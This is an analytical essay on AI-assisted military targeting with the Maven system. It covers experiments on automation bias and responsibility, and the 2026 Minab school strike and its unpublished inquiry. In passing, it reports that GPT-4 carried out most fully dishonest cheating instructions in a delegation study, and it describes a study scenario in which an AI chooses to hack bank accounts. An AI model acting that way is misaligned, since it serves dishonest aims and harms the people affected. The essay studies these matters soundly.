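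CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. Its most striking evidence is a measure of productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller staff also means that far fewer people might notice a mistake.

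### What a review can catch at a given speed

A hypothetical example illustrates how much review time can matter. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, so 100 would harm the wrong people. One reviewer spends 20 seconds on each nomination and catches 30% of the errors, while another spends 30 minutes and catches 80%. These catch rates are invented, and the example assumes that neither reviewer rejects a correct nomination.

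| | 20-second review | 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 80 |
| Errors approved | 70 | 20 |
| Total working time | about 5.6 hours | 500 hours |

In both cases a human approves every strike. The slower method takes 494 more hours and catches 50 more errors, or about ten extra hours of work for each wrongful attack prevented. Most people would consider that worthwhile, but an army in a hurry may not have the time. If headquarters wants all 1,000 decisions within a day, the slower method needs 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20 analysts would have 160 hours, or just under ten minutes per nomination. At 5,000 nominations a day, they would have less than two minutes for each one.

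Real cells do not attack everything the software processes, and sensible reviewers spend longer on doubtful cases. Even so, whoever sets the number of targets and the size of the staff largely determines how many errors reviewers can catch, and the reviewers may have no say in either.

A second reviewer still leaves many errors uncaught, especially when the same evidence misleads both reviewers. If each reviewer catches 30% of errors, one reviewer misses 70 out of 100, and two working independently miss 49. If both look at the same screen and the same misleading image fools them, the number stays close to 70.

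The US Congress took up concerns about speed at a hearing on 16 September 2026, after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions the possible "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The five witnesses included staff from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is moving so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. These warnings are informed, and the arithmetic makes them plausible, but nobody has yet quantified the erosion.

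### How often people defer to the advice

Experiments can measure part of what was made up for the example. Researchers usually ask people to make a judgement, give them advice that contradicts it, and record how often they change their minds.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people operate a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it was friend or enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot also gave an opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

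In a study published the same year, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them revise their answers after receiving advice. In this study, over-reliance followed a curve rather than a steady decline as knowledge of AI increased. The curve resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

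Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right.

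The comparison group was 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

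Even 18.2% is far below the result in Holbrook's experiment. One likely reason is that the aircraft were visible, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But if this explanation is right, a reviewer will probably resist bad advice fairly well when the video shows an unarmed man, and much less well when the software reports a risk score built from phone records.

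The West Point result is encouraging for armed forces that want to reduce automation bias through training. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The comparable civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. This suggests that telling reviewers how reliable a system is may help, at least if they have the training to use the information.

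The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely above chance, and people who can't do a task have good reason to rely on advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't fully separate the effect of training from differences in who enters West Point or changes over the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers. The other military studies they cite mostly concern attitudes, and report that American military respondents trust AI in principle but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it.

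Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, and it can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The researchers also report that cadets in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

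That conclusion looks too strong. The study treats anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, apparently including people whose first answer already agreed with it. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The study counts 1,592, so it seems to have kept nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence of under-reliance, though under-reliance may be common.

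More accurate software can reduce wrong strikes while making reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research on automation bias in 2016 and found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the software in the earlier example improves until only 2% of its 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 30% of the errors. They then approve 14 wrong strikes, fewer than the 20 that a thorough reviewer approved before. Civilians are safer, but human approval now stops six errors instead of 80, so an official who cites it as the main safeguard is exaggerating.

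Research on remedies favours designs that make people check the software's output against independent information. Explanations from the software can backfire if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

Training and design will not help much if the rules call for deference to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that a unit's standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeys such a procedure is not showing automation bias, and the senior people who wrote it are responsible for the mistake.

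## Whether operators feel less responsible, and whom observers blame

Filler fears that layers of software will give leaders "moral insulation" from the killing they order. Researchers have begun to test such predictions in tasks where no one is killed, mostly with students, cadets and paid online participants.

Studies on these questions can seem to conflict, partly because they measure three different things. The sense of agency is the experience of causing something through one's own action. Felt responsibility is how responsible people say they are when asked. Blame is what observers assign afterwards. An analyst might approve a strike with a strong sense of having caused it, say that the software was mostly responsible, and still get all the blame from the public.

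### How researchers measure a sense of agency

Researchers measure felt responsibility and blame by asking for a rating, often from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100. A weakness of self-ratings is that people know what they ought to say.

Many researchers therefore measure agency indirectly, by interval estimation. A participant presses a key, a tone follows a fraction of a second later, and the participant estimates the delay. People estimate a shorter delay when they press the key voluntarily than when something else moves their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

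The differences are often only tens of milliseconds, so researchers average them over many trials. The method also can't show whether someone thinks they did the right thing or would accept blame for the action.

### What orders do without any AI

Armies separated deciding from doing long before they had software, so the effect of orders is a useful baseline. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent freely chose whether to give the victim a painful electric shock and earned €0.05 for each shock. In the other, the commander told the agent what to do each time, and both earned the money. The actual delay before the tone averaged 500 milliseconds.

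| Role | Stated responsibility | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent obeying orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |

Agents who obeyed orders had a weaker sense of agency and said they felt much less responsible. Giving orders did not strengthen commanders' sense of agency, as their time estimates were about the same as when they only watched (475 ms). Yet commanders rated themselves highly responsible. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they should feel responsible and so say they do. The researchers also note that commanders gave spoken orders and pressed no key, which could by itself weaken the effect on their time estimates.

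A weaker sense of agency did not reliably make people harsher. Participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (about 32 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29). In a second experiment, where commanders gave their orders by pressing a key, participants ordered fewer shocks as commanders (31) than they gave as free agents (36).

Military life may change how much agency people feel when they choose freely. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, ran a similar test in which an experimenter gave the orders. Civilian students had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Junior cadets showed no such drop, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely, and privates showed the same pattern. Senior cadets, who had trained as officers, resembled the civilians.

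This study compared different people at different career stages, so it can't prove that training caused the difference. The researchers checked whether the army simply retains people with a strong sense of agency, but the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. A weak sense of agency in a real targeting cell might therefore come more from rank and hierarchy than from software.

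### Cadets with an AI adviser

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to AI-assisted targeting. Military cadets played drone operators on a battlefield and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only one of the three types of trial posed a moral conflict. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI.

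The AI's input influenced cadets' decisions in the morally hard trials. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, rose in those trials. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

The cadets' sense of agency rose when the decision was morally hard, and their stated responsibility fell when an AI was involved. These are different comparisons, so the results are not evidence that AI made the cadets feel more in charge while they claimed less responsibility. A cadet could experience a hard decision as very much their own and still say that an adviser shared responsibility for it.

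The two measures probably also capture different levels of experience. Interval estimates seem to reflect a fairly basic link between a movement and its effect, while a stated rating is a judgement about one's role among others. People can assign some of the responsibility to an AI adviser when they make that judgement. A cadet who claims a little less responsibility may be making an excuse, but the lower rating is reasonable if the advice changed the decision.

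The cadets' stated responsibility fell when the conservative AI advised them, as well as when the aggressive one did. If they had only wanted cover for killing, one might expect it to fall mainly with the aggressive AI. The result fits a simpler explanation, that people who receive advice think of the decision as shared.

That could be equally true of human advice, which Salatino and colleagues did not test. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 American cadets worked with one or the other, and then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of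 those 30 changed their answer again. The study did not measure how responsible the cadets felt, but it gives some reason to suspect that a human staff officer would also have lowered the ratings in Salatino and colleagues' study.

### When the software leaves only one option

Advice can also narrow a person's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online participants each oversee ten short flights of a simulated delivery drone. When a flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine flights, it always left the correct action available.

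Participants with one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. The one-option group also made more accurate decisions than the others, but cutting the number of options from six to two did not detectably improve accuracy.

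The responsibility people disclaimed did not clearly shift to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options, and ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed only between the one-option and six-option groups.

This creates a dilemma for designers of human oversight. The design that best prevented crashes in this experiment left the person nothing to decide, which undermines the reason for having a person there to take responsibility for crashes. Faas and colleagues accept that restricting choices can be reasonable as long as a meaningful choice remains, but in their data the safety benefit appeared only when people had no meaningful choice left.

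Every option in the tenth flight led to a crash, so nobody could have prevented it, yet people who had several options felt more responsible than people who had one. This suggests that even a useless choice may be enough to make someone feel responsible, which strengthens the researchers' warning against "pseudo-choices". However, people with several options had probably also crashed some of the earlier drones by choosing badly. The one-option group had little opportunity to do so, and its lower ratings may be partly due to a better record.

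The task was also very unlike war. The participants were not professional operators, the drone was carrying parcels, and no real person could be hurt. The AI was reliable until the last flight, so the experiment can't show what happens when software regularly hides the right answer. A screen that asks an analyst to approve or reject a target looks like the one-option condition, except that rejecting a target may save lives. In the experiment, rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

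### Using AI to shed responsibility

In the experiments described so far, participants had no choice about using the software. In others, they could use it to do something they might be ashamed of or to avoid a hard decision.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so that lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had a machine report for them, honesty depended on how they instructed it:

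- About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose the data that would train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes a project of 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In it, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

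Vagueness seems to explain much of this distance. The dial let participants in the die-roll task benefit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from other people. However, human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests, while GPT-4, by now an old model, carried out 93%.

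The military parallel is closer for the people who configure a targeting system than for those who review its output. An officer who lowers the cut-off score can put more civilians on the list without naming any of them. The parallel is limited, though, because the participants were cheating for very small sums of money.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested delegation without the selfish motive. The 5,639 participants either chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven, or delegated the choice. In the larger of two studies, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was another person. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was somewhat larger with an AI. This doesn't prove that delegating made them feel less responsible, because people who felt less responsible to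 begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

Better evidence comes from a randomised comparison by Hüholt and Szech. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, participants were more likely to delegate to AI and less likely to delegate to a person. They also rated AI's moral competence slightly higher when the choice was real and an AI was available to make it. Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into trusting the machine so that they can hand over the burden of the decision. In the smaller study, though, only 19% of those who delegated to AI gave shedding responsibility as a reason, against 44% of those who delegated to a person. The most common reason for choosing the AI was that it would decide better. People may have meant this, or they may have been deceiving themselves.

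People may feel less responsible even when the AI only carries out their decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them use ChatGPT to carry out the transfer, which it did by telling the stranger a payment code. About 35% used it, although this took them much longer, and they gave the stranger less than the other participants did. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it. Again, participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some who did may have been planning to give less anyway.

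### Whom observers blame

Studies of onlookers suggest that software takes only some of the blame that operators might hope to shift to it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of military scenarios in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people blame AI systems. Blame for a human-robot team did not differ significantly from blame for a team of two humans.

It is less clear how people divide that blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a car crash to participants and varied whether an AI warning system was switched on. With the system on, the driver's responsibility fell by 28 points on a 200-point scale and the AI's rose by 47, even though participants called the AI a tool. The researchers found no such sharing with an ordinary warning device, but that follow-up study was much smaller, and the driver's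 rating still fell by 17 points.

On the other hand, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI. In four studies, participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group, with no indication of which member had caused it. They held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as less autonomous.

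These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Longin and colleagues compared an active AI with one that was switched off, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. An AI adviser may take some responsibility away from the person it advises, but less than a human adviser would. However, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found in surveys about bail decisions that people blamed AI and human advisers about equally. Respondents still assigned duties such as protecting the defendant's rights mainly to humans.

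Blame depends strongly on who appears to be in control. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports how participants assigned blame in a story where an AI hacks bank accounts. They blamed the user far more than the AI when the user had ordered the hacking (87 against 47 out of 100), but blamed the AI more when the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method (74 against 50). Mentioning the developer reduced the causal role participants assigned to the user but not to the AI. A commander who approves a strike looks more like the user who ordered the hacking, so the public would probably put most of the blame on the commander, unless an inquiry drew attention to the company that built the software.

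Observers may also blame operators for being cautious. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. An analyst who expects that reaction has a reason to approve a doubtful target, particularly if the software has already recommended it.

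### What carries over to real operations

Operators can feel more or less responsible than they are. A careless reviewer may have felt like a spectator, and a careful one may feel terrible guilt over an error that nobody could have caught. Blame from observers does not establish who is responsible, and it can turn an operator who had little control into a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the system's failure.

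The experiments make it plausible that AI advice lowers the responsibility operators say they feel, and that losing any real choice lowers it further. The effects are probably a different size in real operators, who train for the work, answer to superiors and may watch people die. Devitt (2022) cites an air force study in which about 6% of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft had post-traumatic stress disorder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance and screens simply numb people.

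The biggest open question is whether operators who feel less responsible also check less carefully. This seems likely, but these experiments don't establish it. The one-option group in the drone study decided faster, but it also had less to decide. The shock experiments found no consistent link between a weaker sense of agency and doing more harm.

Devitt proposes studying this among military personnel with the critical decision method, an established interview technique in which a researcher takes someone back through a decision they made. Devitt adds questions about responsibility, agency and capability. For example, the researcher would ask "At what decision points did you feel responsible?" and whether the person felt free to apply their own considerations. Investigators would use the answers alongside existing tests of how well the person understood the situation.

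Devitt warns of moral disengagement at one extreme and, at the other, moral injury, in which people carry more guilt than their part in a large system warrants. The aim is therefore not to make operators feel as responsible as possible. The most useful answers may be those that conflict with the official procedure. If the rules say that an analyst decides whether a target is valid, but analysts keep reporting that they did not feel free to reject one, the army has found a problem it can investigate before anyone is killed.

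## The Minab school strike and responsibility spread over many people

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. A preliminary military investigation found that American forces had hit the school by mistake, officials and others familiar with its findings told the New York Times (2026). The Pentagon has not published a full account, so most of the explanation comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. They describe an error that many people could have caught over about ten years.

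### The strike and the death toll

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, staff began phoning parents and asking them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some parents had reached the school and others were on their way when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said this was at about 10:45, but a father who survived remembered arriving at 11:20, before the first explosion.

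That father's account comes from the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). For the same article, eight munitions experts reviewed a video of a missile striking a building near the school. They said the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. Israel denies any role in the strike.

Iranian state media settled on a death toll of 168, but several Western reports attribute a figure of at least 175 to Iranian sources. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182. Airwars spent months checking names against public sources and identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the total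 between 157 and 168, which is probably the most reliable estimate.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. According to the Post's reading of satellite images, a wall separated the two from 2015, the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. Just Security, a national security law journal, points out that the school also had a "years-long online presence".

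The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. For this building, that agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The Post's source, who knew the targeting process, could not say which.

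The entry for the building was wrong. One person told the Post that it identified the building as a factory, while later reports describe a naval facility. People briefed on the investigation told the New York Times that Central Command officers then used outdated DIA data to create the strike's coordinates.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several more times but did not update the database entry.

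The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to MIDB, and some target data that the military used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The error in the Minab entry was therefore of a known type.

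A separate "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites should have been a second defence. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The office was updating it until Hegseth cut its staff.

The most serious allegation, from CNN's sources, is that in the weeks just before the war senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

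### Maven and the human approvals

Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. According to the Post, the Maven Smart System suggested targets during the planning for the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post did not report that Maven suggested the school. A former senior defence official told the paper that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this site was not already on a list. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, but the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

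The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's part in the strike as unclear, but cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that mentions an "AI-generated target list". This could mean that software picked out the building as a target, or that it compiled a list from entries people had written years earlier. AI would have done much to make the school a target only in the first case.

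People had to approve the target either way. After the legal review, a three-star commander usually gives final approval. Nobody has said publicly who approved this one. In an optional step called target vetting, staff also check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

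Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts him. At least one human was in the loop, and probably several were.

### What each contributor could have known

The table follows the error from the database to the political leadership. Hardly anyone involved has given a public explanation, so the last column is mostly a reconstruction of what they could reasonably argue.

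| Contributor | What they did or failed to do | What they could have known | What they could say in their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database owners (the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff) | Left a school listed as a military site for about ten years | Satellite images showed the wall, the entrances and the play area | They had thousands of entries to maintain, largely by hand |
| Analysts | One recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the target database; later reviewers did not update the entry | The 2019 analyst knew; later reviewers could have compared old and new images | The 2019 analyst did report the change, and the later reviewers may never have seen the note |
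| Software (Maven) and its developers | Ranked and located targets using military data; its part in nominating the school is unclear | Developers could foresee that old data would produce bad targets | Software has no defence to offer, but its developers could say that it worked as designed and that the military controlled the data |
| Verification staff | Did not catch the error before the strike | A recent image or an internet search might have revealed the school | They had a very long list and no specific reason to doubt this entry |
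| Military lawyers | Presumably cleared a target that the file described as military | Probably little, unless they asked about the age of the intelligence | They advise on the facts they receive |
| Commanders | Approved the strike, reportedly after bypassing warnings | Some of the intelligence was years old | The warnings concerned old data and did not identify a school |
| Political leaders | Ordered the war and cut the staff who work on civilian harm | Old data and fewer checks make mistakes more likely | They did not choose the building, and the entry was out of date before Trump first took office |

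The lawyers may have the best excuse, although a lawyer who never asks how old the intelligence is gives up a useful check. The 2019 analyst arguably did the job and bears little blame, except perhaps for not following up on the correction.

The commanders have the weakest defence, if CNN's sources are right. A warning that intelligence is years old shows that nobody has recently checked whether the building is a school, even though it does not identify the building as one. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The site was fixed and no enemy was about to escape, so planners could have re-examined it at any point before the war.

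The time needed for those checks depends on how many targets carried the warning, which is not public. If 600 of the first 1,000 did, and rechecking each took half an hour, the total would be 300 hours, or about two days' work for 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Planning lasted weeks. Analysts had other work, and some sites would have taken much longer, but checking still seems to have been possible.

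### Competing explanations

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a March article for Semafor, Albergotti (2026) reported that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign told him that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and an internet search would have turned up the school.

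Later reporting has supported the first half of this account by adding to the evidence of stale data and missed corrections. The claim about AI is less secure. Software that can compare images can prevent a mistake only if someone uses it to compare them, and Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested such a check. His article also appeared months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. The article rules out the possibility that AI misread an image, but AI could also have contributed if people trusted a system that repeated an old error.

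Defense One (2026) argued in a March analysis that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. The entry had been wrong for about a decade, so speed cannot explain the error, but it may help explain why nobody corrected it in time. Three people who knew the vetting process told the Post that older targets might not have been vetted again because of the scale and pace of the operation. Headquarters wanted a list long enough for 1,000 strikes in a day, and software made such a list practical to produce and use.

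Bloomberg's investigation in September, which drew on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, brought AI back into the explanation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Its headline blames AI alone, which the findings do not support.

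Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence than most of Semafor's, though they too were unnamed. The word "overreliance" could mean that reviewers believed what Maven displayed, which looks like automation bias. It could also mean that headquarters used Maven to replace analysts who would once have spent hours on the work. That would be a staffing decision by senior officials, and the reviewers may have done as well as anyone could in the time they had. Neither is a software malfunction, so Bloomberg's and Semafor's accounts differ less than their headlines suggest.

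In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that asking whether AI was involved is the wrong question. She compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. In both, she argues, operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. The military called each a tragic incident or mistake. Crootof blames a deeply flawed targeting process, which AI can make worse by spreading bad data and human error faster and over more targets. She thinks adding a person to approve the AI's output does not fix this process, because people tend to defer to machines.

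Crootof argues that the Pentagon already knew how to do better. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. In 2022 the department adopted an action plan to reduce such errors, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, she writes, the department scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions.

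Crootof's explanation fits the evidence best because it allows for the old database, the lost note, the pressure for speed and the misuse of software. One weakness is that the cuts under Hegseth explain only part of the failure. The Minab entry had already been out of date for several years when the 2022 plan began, and the new staff had not corrected it by the time of the cuts. They might have done so if they had kept their jobs, but nobody has shown this.

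A process also cannot be held responsible, and an institution might say "the process failed" to avoid naming anyone. Crootof avoids this problem by holding leaders responsible for the process they chose, but a decade of neglect involves many leaders. She also argues that existing law holds no one accountable for accidents in war unless someone acted wilfully, and she favours a way to compensate victims.

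### The unpublished inquiry

Two separate reviews followed the strike. The first was the routine combat assessment, which has three stages. According to CNN's sources, staff completed two of them within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

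The second was a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, who submitted the findings to the command in April. The command that carried out the strike has therefore controlled the report since. CNN's sources said the command had also restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, although these might help commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid similar mistakes.

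One source accused the Pentagon of "damage control". CNN's sources linked this to a third-stage Defense Intelligence Agency assessment a year earlier that contradicted Trump's claim that strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation, saying that the formal investigation had replaced the third stage because an incident this serious needed reviewers who had no part in the strike. That is a fair reason to keep the DIA from leading the inquiry, since its own data was at issue. The official attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and involved many layers, which makes the number of contributors a reason the public has not yet been told about any of them.

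Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for information about the strike. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth. Their questions, quoted by Common Dreams, included whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. In a letter of 13 July, 25 senators demanded the unredacted investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent a recurrence and a briefing, all within a week (U.S. Senate, 2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

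In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report on the Minab school strike would not be released before the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats this and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

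President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough, and in June said "I don't think it was us". In July he told Fox News that an American mistake was possible but that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command has changed its procedures without waiting for the report. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg article from September, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public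 information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes directly address the Minab error. Software that compared the database entry with a recent image or an online map would have had a good chance of detecting the school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so a flagged entry stays wrong until somebody updates it.

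Adding more warnings also does little to stop commanders from bypassing them. If CNN's account is accurate, the military already had automatic alerts in February about old intelligence. Alerts would give better protection if a commander could not approve a target until a named person had resolved any alert about it. The reported changes include no such rule.

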